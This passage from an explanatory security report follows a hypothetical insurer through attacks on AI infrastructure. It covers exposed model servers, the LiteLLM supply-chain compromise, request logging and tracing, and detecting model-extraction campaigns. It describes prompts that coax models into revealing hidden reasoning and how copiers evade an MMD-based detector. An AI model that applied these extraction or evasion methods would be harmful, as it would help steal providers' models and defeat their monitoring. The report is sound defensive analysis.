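In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) studied attacks on such servers for Pillar Security, which sells tools to find and protect them. They set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated servers with common configuration mistakes, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. They traced some of the activity to a marketplace that advertises discounted access to more than 30 AI providers. On average, computers linked to the marketplace tested a server two to eight hours after public scanning activity. If the insurer opened a server to the internet in the evening, attackers might therefore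 test it by morning.

Cohen and Fogel's longer version of the report attributes the 35,000 sessions to several attackers, although the first version presents them alongside the marketplace. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to files, databases and other tools. The reported average of 972 sessions a day fits 36 days of recording better than the stated 40. The finding that attackers actively look for open servers still holds, but sessions on a decoy don't show how many real servers are open or how many the marketplace has sold access to.

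According to Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking*, Google described scripts that attackers use to look for exposed Ollama servers and install their own models on them.

An open model server usually loses its owner less money than a stolen provider key, because its hardware limits how much work it can do. The exposed data may matter more, since an open server can reveal conversations, and one connected to the insurer's database through MCP could give a stranger access to policyholders' records. Key rotation, expiry dates and leak scanners don't protect an open server. The insurer has to require authentication or, better, put the server on a private network that only the insurer's gateway can reach, so that requests to this model go through the same checks as requests to every other model.

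### What a gateway puts at risk

Storing every provider key in one gateway reduces the number of places where a key can leak, but a single break-in exposes them all. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on the limits set on the virtual keys the gateway issues.

Suppose the insurer has *n* applications and each one has a provider key that a thief could use to spend up to *C* a day. If each application has a probability *p* of a break-in during a year, the expected daily exposure from these break-ins is *npC*. With a gateway, the applications hold virtual keys with a lower cap, *c*, but the gateway itself has a probability *g* of a break-in that exposes all *n* provider keys. The gateway reduces the expected exposure only if

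$$npc + ngC < npC, \quad\text{or}\quad g < p\left(1 - \frac{c}{C}\right)$$

If the provider's cap is $200 a day and the virtual key's cap is $50, the gateway has to be at least 25% less likely to suffer a break-in than an average application to avoid increasing the expected exposure. If both caps are $200, the gateway adds to the expected exposure however secure it is. With 20 applications, the most that a single break-in can expose also rises from $200 a day to $4,000. This comparison leaves out the gateway's other benefits, such as narrower routes and better records, but it shows that virtual keys need tight limits to justify concentrating the risk.

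Attackers are targeting the systems that store keys. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) describe attacks in which intruders exploited exposed LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials and used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Gund and Maniath write for Microsoft, which sells software to detect such attacks. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Exploit AI Infrastructure to Steal API Keys* reports that the attackers also targeted two other products that companies use to connect AI systems to their data and automated tasks.

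Google's investigators found an attacker who used a LiteLLM flaw to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. A virtual key's limits depend on the gateway software that enforces them, and an intruder who becomes an administrator can raise the gateway's budgets or create new keys. The insurer should therefore set spending caps at the provider too, where an intruder in the gateway can't change them.

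Providers and aggregators can leak as well. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, put decoy secrets in nearly 2 million requests to AI services. He sent each secret only once, to one provider, so that he could trace any leak. Attackers used hundreds of his decoy Amazon keys, some within hours, and Moore found signs of compromise at three or more hosting providers, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. Some stolen secrets came from requests that the provider had rejected before they reached a model, so Moore concluded that somebody had copied the data at the entrance to the provider's systems, where a gateway sits.

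Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* says that the leaks occurred even though the companies involved claimed not to store customers' data. It names specific companies, but bases those accusations on Moore's own tracing. Hundreds of misused keys among nearly 2 million requests may be a small share, though not every request contained an Amazon key. The insurer's practical answer is to remove passwords and keys from prompts before they leave its gateway.

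### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Developers had downloaded LiteLLM, the open-source gateway, 95 million times in the month before the attack, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise*.

In a notice reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, LiteLLM said it believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner its developers ran when preparing each release. Halting Problems' *LiteLLM Python SDK PyPI Hijacking & Cascading Trust Failure* reports that the attackers had tampered with Trivy and used it to steal LiteLLM's long-lived token for publishing to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages.

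At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published a tampered version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7. They uploaded it directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's usual release process, according to Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting litellm package, versions [1.82.7][1.82.8]* (2026). The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a customer who inspected it would not have found the malicious code. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, with an extra file that ran the malicious code when Python started.

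An error by the attackers helped expose them. The malware in version 1.82.8 accidentally copied itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, an AI research company. The company's researchers identified the problem at 11:48, according to the timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says the company was the first to report it to PyPI. At 12:44, the attackers flooded the public discussion on GitHub with automated comments and used stolen developer accounts to close it. PyPI blocked further downloads at 13:38.

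LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the tampered versions were available for about 40 minutes, but Integrity360's times give two hours and 59 minutes. At the previous month's average rate, LiteLLM would have had about 88,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 390,000 in three hours. Many of those downloads would have been older versions or automatic repeats, so neither number is an estimate of victims. A company checking whether it installed a tampered version should search the whole three hours, since the extra work is small.

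*LiteLLM Supply Chain Security Review* (pedrorocha-net, 2026) reports that the malicious code looked for SSH keys (which let people log in to servers), cloud logins, AI API keys and other secrets in a program's settings. It also installed a backdoor and could spread through Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. On a gateway, it could have taken the keys to every provider at once. It could also steal from a programmer's laptop, because many AI tools install LiteLLM without their users knowing.

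Removing the package therefore wasn't enough. VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials* reports LiteLLM's warning that any system with either version installed or run on it might have exposed its credentials. An affected insurer would have had to replace its provider keys, cloud logins, SSH keys, database passwords and any other secret on the machine. It should have rebuilt the machine first, since a backdoor could steal the replacements. According to its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM paused releases and published a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March.

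The attack didn't affect customers who used LiteLLM's official container image, because the image installed pinned versions of its components instead of fetching the newest ones from PyPI. This is unusually good evidence for a control, since the same attack reached other users. But a customer that never updates also keeps old flaws, such as the one that gave an attacker administrator credentials, so someone still has to check security fixes and install them promptly.

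LiteLLM could have made the theft harder by using a publishing token that expired within minutes. This might not have stopped attackers already inside the release process, but it would have given them much less time. The company said the attackers in October used a key that it had failed to revoke.

### Which controls would have helped

The table sorts the main controls by what they would probably have done in each case.

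| Case | Would have prevented it | Would have limited the loss | Would have made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cloud logins (Sysdig, Google) | Fixing the flaw that let intruders in, or denying the login permission to use AI models | A spending cap on the whole organisation, and a block on unused regions | Budgets and virtual keys in the victim's own gateway |
| Azure OpenAI keys | Keeping keys out of public pages, or accepting them only from the customer's network | Quick revocation | A spending cap, for the people in the images |
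| Application secrets on GitHub (Microsoft) | Blocking the secret before publication, or using an identity with no stored secret | Giving the application fewer permissions | Deleting the secret from the latest version of the code |
| Open model servers (Cohen and Fogel) | Authentication, or a private network | Limits on use and on the tools the server can reach | Rotation, expiry dates and leak scanners |
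| Secrets in prompts (Moore) | Removing secrets before sending the request | Narrow permissions and early expiry for each secret | A promise not to store data, if an intruder copies requests as they arrive |
| LiteLLM in March 2026 | Installing only fixed, checked versions | Provider-side spending caps and limits on where each key works | Budgets in the gateway, once a thief has the provider's keys |

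Short-lived access tokens would have helped in several of these cases, but less against the fastest thieves. Many access tokens last an hour, so an agent that needs five minutes can finish well before they expire. Narrow permissions would still limit what it could take.

These cases are strong evidence against the premise that credentials stay with their owners, and they show that owners can lose a credential without being careless. The Azure customers seem to have published their own keys, but LiteLLM's users lost theirs through a tool their supplier used, and Moore's decoys leaked from companies that had only received them in a prompt. The insurer can train its programmers to look after keys and still lose some in either of the last two ways. It therefore has to limit what each key can do, on the assumption that some will leak.

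A thief using a stolen provider key or cloud login bypasses the insurer's gateway but must still go through the provider's, where any cap or permission set for the insurer's account still applies. With an open server, there is no outside provider, so the insurer's own settings are the only protection.

Companies that don't use AI models need some of these controls too, because intruders have turned on AI services in accounts where they were off. Brucato recommends Amazon's service control policies, which set the maximum permissions for any login in an organisation's accounts. A company that doesn't need AI models can use such a policy to forbid them everywhere, so that an intruder with a stolen login from one of its ordinary accounts can't turn them on.

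## Request records and tracing misuse to its source

The insurance company's gateway can enforce quotas and routing limits while storing little more than a few counters, but tracing a harmful request to a person requires records, often from several companies. Suppose the provider tells the insurer that someone used the insurer's website assistant two days ago to ask how to grow a dangerous bacterium. The provider can identify the account and the key, but only the insurer can identify the policyholder, and only if its gateway stored enough information at the time.

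### What a request record should hold

A useful record of that request might look like this.

| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 24 November 2026, 14:03:27.418 UTC | Matches the request with entries in other logs |
| Request number | GW-58210 | Identifies this call |
| Previous hop | WEB-7731, from the insurer's website | Leads to the website's own record of the visit |
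| Next hop | PR-90466, from the provider | Lets both companies find the same call |
| Credential | Key 14, "website assistant" | Identifies the key to revoke |
| Account | Customer services | Identifies the department responsible |
| End user | A code for one policyholder | Separates this person from 39,999 others |
| Network address | 203.0.113.45, passed on by the website | Helps to distinguish the policyholder from someone who stole the login |
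| Model | "scribe-latest" requested, Scribe 4 in Frankfurt used | Shows which safeguards applied |
| Tokens | 46 in, 612 out | Hints at whether the model refused or answered at length |
| Decision | Admitted under rule 6, within quota | Shows whether a control failed or nobody had set one |

The record names the key but leaves out the secret, so someone who steals the log can't use it to call the model.

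When two companies compare logs, a shared request number lets them match each request exactly. Matching by time alone would leave about 20 candidates if the insurer sends five requests a second and its clock may be up to two seconds ahead of or behind the provider's.

Network addresses are less reliable because each server can detect only the address of the machine that called it. The insurer's gateway detects the address of the website's server, and the provider detects the address of the gateway. The website can pass on the policyholder's address, but the gateway should accept a forwarded address only from the insurer's own servers, since anyone else could invent one.

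The gateway should also record requests that it refuses or answers with a cached response, because the provider never receives them. It should send every record directly to a separate system where it can add entries but not change them. Otherwise, an intruder who gains administrator access to the gateway could erase the evidence.

### Full text, summaries, fingerprints and metadata

None of those fields contains the question itself. The insurer could store the full text, a short summary, a fingerprint calculated from the text, or only the metadata in the table.

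| What the gateway keeps | What an investigator can establish | What a leak exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Exactly what the caller asked and how the model answered | Medical details, passwords and anything else people typed |
| Summary | The subject and apparent purpose, if the summariser noticed them | The subject, and sometimes the person |
| Fingerprint | Whether the text is identical to one the investigator already has | Any text short or predictable enough to guess |
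| Metadata alone | Who called, when, how much and which model | People's habits, such as a policyholder's repeated visits at 3 a.m. |

A fingerprint can reveal the content it records if that content is predictable. Nobody can reverse the hash function, but a thief who has the log can hash likely prompts and look for matches. Suppose many policyholders ask whether their policy covers some illness. With 10,000 illnesses and 50 ways of phrasing the question, there are 500,000 likely prompts, which an ordinary laptop can hash in about a second. A long, unpredictable letter is safe from this attack, but a standard form in which only the name and the date vary may not be.

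The remedy is a keyed hash, which mixes a secret into the calculation. A thief without the secret can't test guesses, although an employee who has it still can. The codes that stand for policyholders also need a keyed hash. If the insurer makes them by hashing email addresses without a secret, anyone with a list of email addresses can match the codes to people.

Fingerprints are also a poor way to find copiers, because changing one letter of a prompt changes the whole hash. A campaign that varies each prompt slightly produces no matching fingerprints.

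Summaries can handle such variations but may omit important details. Anthropic's September report describes a copier that extracted Claude's hidden reasoning by telling it to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. A summariser might reasonably write "user requests a translation". In the campaign attributed to Alibaba, every request contained a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. This instruction connected the requests, but the rest of a request could be an ordinary programming task, and a one-line summary would probably describe only the task. An operator that relies on summaries should therefore record unusual instructions and output formats separately from the subject.

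Even the full text of a conversation can look innocent. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, while the studio advertised the service as fully human. The instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money, so investigators had to look across accounts.

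### Linking separate accounts

Providers link accounts by looking for things that unrelated customers seldom share, such as a payment card, a network address, the timing of activity or a way of writing prompts. Timing can help reveal that someone copying a model has spread the work over several accounts, because the accounts may start together or one may take over just as another reaches its limit.

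How much a match proves depends on how often it happens by chance. Suppose that one in 10,000 pairs of unrelated accounts shares a block of network addresses, one in 1,000 uses the same prompt template, and one in 500 has closely matching hours of activity. If these coincidences are independent, all three occur together in one pair out of

$$10{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 500 = 5 \text{ billion}$$

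A provider with 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs of accounts, so it should expect one innocent pair to match on all three counts, and such a match is therefore not conclusive.

Similarities between accounts usually aren't independent. Thirty students in a programming class share a university network, work at the same hour and paste in the same assignment. Their accounts form 435 matching pairs, even though none of the students is copying anything. A shared payment card would be better evidence against them than another similarity in their prompts, because the class explains similar prompts but not a shared card.

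Investigators also need to establish whom a link identifies. While looking into biological research, Anthropic found an account that had been used to write a grant application for work on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Somebody had opened the account shortly before using it, with a randomly generated email address, and the operator's logins led to proxies shared with an account farm that Anthropic had already banned. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had spent about an hour on the grant application. The shared proxies therefore identified the account's supplier but not the scientist, and Anthropic could tell the customers apart only by the content of their requests.

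Linking accounts in chains makes it easier to group unrelated accounts by mistake. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, a program may put all three in one group even though A and C have nothing in common. A single busy relay can link hundreds of strangers this way.

### From a group of accounts to a company

Evidence that accounts are linked doesn't identify who runs them. In February, Anthropic attributed accounts to three companies with what it called high confidence, on somewhat different grounds for each. It used request metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the company. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff there. For MiniMax, Anthropic combined metadata with signs of shared infrastructure and checked the timing against the company's public product plans. It detected that campaign before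 MiniMax had released the model it was training.

The match with named employees seems the strongest of these grounds, though Anthropic doesn't say which metadata it used. Callers can enter false information in fields they fill in themselves, but a login from a company's own network is harder to fake. An employee might also use Claude without the employer's approval, but that is a less likely explanation for millions of requests. Timing is weaker evidence, because AI companies release models so often that many campaigns would coincide with some launch.

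Outsiders can check very little of this. The February announcement contains one approximate example of a prompt, with no addresses, account details or records. Anthropic disclosed more about the dating apps, publishing domain names, a network address, the address of a server on Google's cloud and the names of app packages, all of which other investigators can look up. Even with these details, outsiders can more easily confirm that a network exists than what it did with Claude.

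Researchers outside the companies can look for traces of copying in released models. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports on work by eight researchers from seven institutions suggesting that Moonshot may have found a way to obtain hidden reasoning from American models. Such evidence can help show what a model was trained on, but the provider's logs are still needed to show who sent the requests.

OpenAI was less certain than Anthropic about its July campaign. It couldn't tell whether a single actor was behind all the activity, and attributed only a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI didn't say how many of the users belonged to that cluster. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details "for security reasons".

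A prompt that extracts a model's reasoning can spread between people who have never met. Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers were testing a related attack on OpenAI's models in early July, about when the copying campaign began. An investigator who relied on the prompt pattern alone could have mistaken the researchers for the people behind the campaign.

By 20 November, OpenAI was also attributing some of the attempts to DeepSeek, according to OKDiario. It had already told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reports. Accusations from two companies are stronger evidence than an accusation from one, but these aren't fully independent. Both companies compete with DeepSeek, and they share information about copiers, so an error by one could lead the other to the wrong accounts.

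### A detector for copying

Before a provider can trace misuse, it has to notice suspicious traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Florida State University, tests whether a batch of requests differs as a whole from ordinary traffic, even if each request looks harmless.

The detector uses an existing language model to turn every request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares a batch, or window, of 1,500 incoming requests with samples of past requests from honest users. The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

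$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here *x* and *x′* are requests from the honest sample, *y* and *y′* are requests from the new window, and *k* measures how similar two requests are, from 0 to 1. The bars mark averages over many pairs. If requests are as similar across the two groups as within them, say 0.3 on average in every comparison, the result is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. If the new requests are repetitive and unlike the old ones, averaging 0.5 among themselves and 0.2 across the groups, while the honest sample's average stays at 0.3, the result is 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.4.

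The researchers set the alarm threshold by comparing honest samples with each other 1,000 times and choosing the level that 95% of the results stayed below. With one comparison per new window, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%, close to the expected rate of about 5%. Their method averages 20 comparisons per window, which lowered the rate to 0.3% because an average varies much less than a single result.

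The researchers tested 14 pairs of attack and normal requests from four published extraction methods. The attack requests included medical questions, prompts built from a reading-comprehension test and text derived from Wikipedia. The detector caught every window in which attack requests made up at least a quarter of the total, 93.7% of windows with a 10% share and 59.0% of those with a 5% share. One rival method caught 70.5% at the 5% level but wrongly flagged 14.2% of honest windows. PRADA, the detector from 2018, did badly with text in its original form. It flagged 51.6% of honest users' streams and 49.0% of attackers', so its alarms did not distinguish attackers from honest users.

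A copier who knew about the detector could choose less conspicuous requests. On one task, this reduced detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from about 76% to 67%. The researchers warn that a more determined attacker might evade detection with a smaller loss of accuracy.

The 0.3% false-alarm rate needs the most caution because it comes from 2,100 honest windows, which means about six false alarms. Those windows also came from the same collections of text as the samples they were compared with, whereas a real provider has customers whose work looks nothing like the average. The insurer's letter summariser, for example, sends thousands of similar requests about claims, and a detector trained on general traffic might flag it every day. The provider could compare each customer's requests with their earlier ones, but new accounts have no history,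 and a copier who started long ago would look normal. When the researchers let attack requests make up 5% of the supposedly honest sample, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows.

Large windows are also hard to fill from a single account. The accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged about 667 exchanges each, so a typical one would never have filled a window of 1,500. The detector worked with windows of 100 when all or most of the requests came from an attacker, but at that size it caught only 1.2% of windows in which the attacker's share was 5%. A provider could fill larger windows by combining accounts, but after an alarm it would still have to work out which accounts were responsible.

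### Why most alarms could be false

Even if the 0.3% false-positive rate is right, most alarms would come from honest customers because a provider has so many of them. Suppose the provider tests one window from each of a million accounts every day, and copiers run 100 of those accounts. If the detector catches all 100, it also flags 0.3% of the other 999,900, or about 3,000 honest accounts. Only 100 of the roughly 3,100 alarms, about 3.2%, are real.

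In general, if a fraction π of accounts belongs to copiers, the detector catches a fraction *d* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$P = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half of the alarms to be real in this example, *f* would have to be about 0.01%. The Florida State test was too small to establish a rate that low, because at that rate a test of 2,100 windows would produce at least one false alarm only about one time in five.

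If each alarm takes ten minutes of staff time, 3,100 alarms a day take 517 hours, or about 65 people. Closing every flagged account automatically would be much cheaper but would cut off 30 honest customers for each copier.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes have different causes from those of the first. Suppose the provider also checks for shared payment cards and proxies, and this check catches 90% of the copiers but only 1% of the honest accounts already flagged. That leaves 90 copiers and 30 honest customers, so three-quarters of the remaining alarms are real, and the staff need 20 hours a day to review them. Another test of the prompts would probably help less, because a customer whose unusual work triggers one such test is likely to trigger the next.

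### Where the trail breaks

With the record from November, the insurer can trace the question to the policyholder in a few steps. The provider gives the insurer its request number, the insurer finds the matching entry and the code, and the website's log links that code to a login. If the policyholder denies asking the question, the network address may show whether somebody else was using the account.

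A provider that traces a request to a relay finds an account opened with a false or rented identity. Identifying the sender then depends on the relay's operator, who may know who sent the request but has strong reasons not to say. The sender may also be another reseller with customers of its own.

Aggregators are different because many are legitimate businesses with records of their customers. When an aggregator strips customers' identifying details from requests, the provider has to ask it who sent a request and can't compare the sender with users seen elsewhere. Cooperation can partly make up for the missing details. According to Tom's Hardware, after the July campaign OpenAI worked with third-party providers to disrupt accounts whose traffic came through their services.

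When a customer sends no end-user identifiers, the provider can trace misuse only to that customer. An honest customer that keeps its own log can still identify the user. If the customer's application calls the provider directly and stores nothing, there is no way to find the user.

Requests made with a stolen key can leave a complete record that points to the wrong person. Anthropic describes criminals who took AI keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider's records for those weeks would have led to the key's owner. Only something the thief couldn't easily copy, such as the owner's usual network address, would have suggested that someone else was using the key.

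Finally, every organization in the chain has to keep its logs until somebody asks for them. If the provider notices a problem 40 days after a request, but the insurer deletes its records after 30, the insurer can't answer the provider's questions about it.

### Sharing indicators between companies

Copiers use several providers at once, and each provider sees only the activity on its own service. Companies therefore exchange indicators, such as domain names, network addresses and prompt patterns, that others can look for in their own traffic. According to a Fudan University article (2026) on the distillation dispute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a way to coordinate against unauthorised copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI shared its findings from July with the forum and the US government. Anthropic gave details of the dating apps to other AI companies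 whose models the apps' studio used for jobs such as moderating photographs. It also gave Apple and Google evidence about how the apps got past store reviews.

Indicators go out of date, because a network address used by a relay in July may be assigned to a family by November. Publishing an indicator also warns the people being tracked, who can buy a new domain name for a few dollars, so companies have reason to share the most useful indicators privately.

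Private sharing creates its own risk for customers. If one provider wrongly lists the insurer's network address and three others block it automatically, the insurer loses access to all its models at once and may not know whom to ask. Each indicator should include a date, the reason for suspicion and an expiry date, and the company that receives it should look for its own evidence before closing an account.

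Hashing the indicators doesn't make them anonymous. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so a computer that hashes 10 million a second can test them all in about seven minutes. Payment card numbers are also easy to guess, since a thief who knows the six digits that identify the bank has at most a billion to try. A keyed hash protects both from outsiders, but every company in the exchange needs the key to make comparisons, so any of them could use it to guess the original values.

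### How much to keep, and for how long

Keeping more request records for longer gives investigators more evidence, but it also exposes more data to theft. If the insurer handles 20,000 requests a day and keeps the full text for 30 days, a thief who copies the log gets the text of 600,000 requests. Keeping the text for a year raises that to 7.3 million.

The campaign against OpenAI illustrates how much evidence a short retention period can lose. The first activity was on 1 July, and OpenAI had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. A log that kept seven days of text would by then have gone back only to 21 July, before the largest spikes but long after the start. A 30-day log would have covered the whole campaign. The Alibaba campaign lasted from May to July, and by its end a 30-day log would have lost the first two months. Metadata kept for a year would still have shown which accounts were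 active, and it exposes much less than the text does.

A common compromise is to keep request text for 30 days. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept API prompts and answers for up to that long to look for abuse. Some customers negotiate zero retention, under which the provider stores neither the prompt nor the answer after handling the request. The provider can still run classifiers as the text passes through and keep the metadata, but it can't search the text later. If it learns on 28 July what a new extraction prompt looks like, it can search the month's stored text from other customers for earlier examples, but it has no stored text from zero-retention customers.

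Anthropic argues for keeping text because a classifier can't reliably tell from a biology request whether the user means to develop a treatment or a weapon. It says a provider also needs evidence about the user and enough stored data to recognise misuse. According to Anthropic, researchers linked to hostile states evade its controls by abusing zero retention, among other methods. When it searched 30 days of activity connected with such states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, some of which could have had military uses.

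The same search also supports the other side. Most of the 35 efforts were ordinary civilian science, so the search exposed the work of people who had done nothing dangerous, though some may have broken Anthropic's regional rules. In the base-rate example, staff would investigate 3,000 honest accounts a day to find 100 copiers. People tell models about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and they paste in other people's secrets. A company can promise to use its logs only against abuse, but it can't control what a thief does with them, and deleting the text is the only sure way to keep it from being stolen.

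A court can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US judge in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The requirement lasted until that September. OpenAI said the order didn't affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because it had stored none of their data.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies to keep personal data longer than its purpose requires, but doesn't set a number of days. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide or use a high-risk system to keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months, once the rules for such systems apply. A system that sets an individual's price for health insurance is on the high-risk list, but the insurer's letter summariser probably isn't. The insurer may therefore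 have to keep the pricing system's logs for six months, yet need to justify keeping the summariser's records for six weeks. The Act's logging rules mainly cover events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, which a company can often record without the full text of every prompt.

Summaries can reduce the conflict between privacy and tracing misuse. In 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio, which uses a model to summarise conversations without private details, groups similar ones and drops groups that are too small. Staff can then study what thousands of people are doing without reading their conversations. This suits searches for copying campaigns, which are large and repetitive. It is much less useful for finding a single policyholder who asks one question about a bacterium, because dropping small groups to protect privacy would also drop that conversation.

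Limits on who can read request records matter as much as how many days the records are kept. The Florida State researchers recommend limiting access and retention, having a person review any enforcement decision, and giving affected users a clear way to appeal. An operator can also require staff to give a case number before opening a conversation, and log each time they open one. The log discourages staff from reading conversations out of curiosity and helps the operator find out afterwards what a dishonest employee read.

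The insurer could sensibly keep metadata for a year and the full text for 30 days, encrypted and separate from the metadata. If a request comes under investigation, staff can copy its text into a case file and keep it until the case closes. Because the insurer would hold the text itself, it could accept zero retention at the provider and still trace a policyholder.

Zero retention requires the provider to trust the insurer. A relay could sign the same contract, keep no records and get the same privacy, which is the abuse Anthropic complains of. Providers therefore have good reason to offer zero retention only to organisations whose identity they have checked, and to refuse it for their most dangerous functions. This disadvantages people who want privacy and can't or won't prove who they are, including some who only want to keep an illness private.
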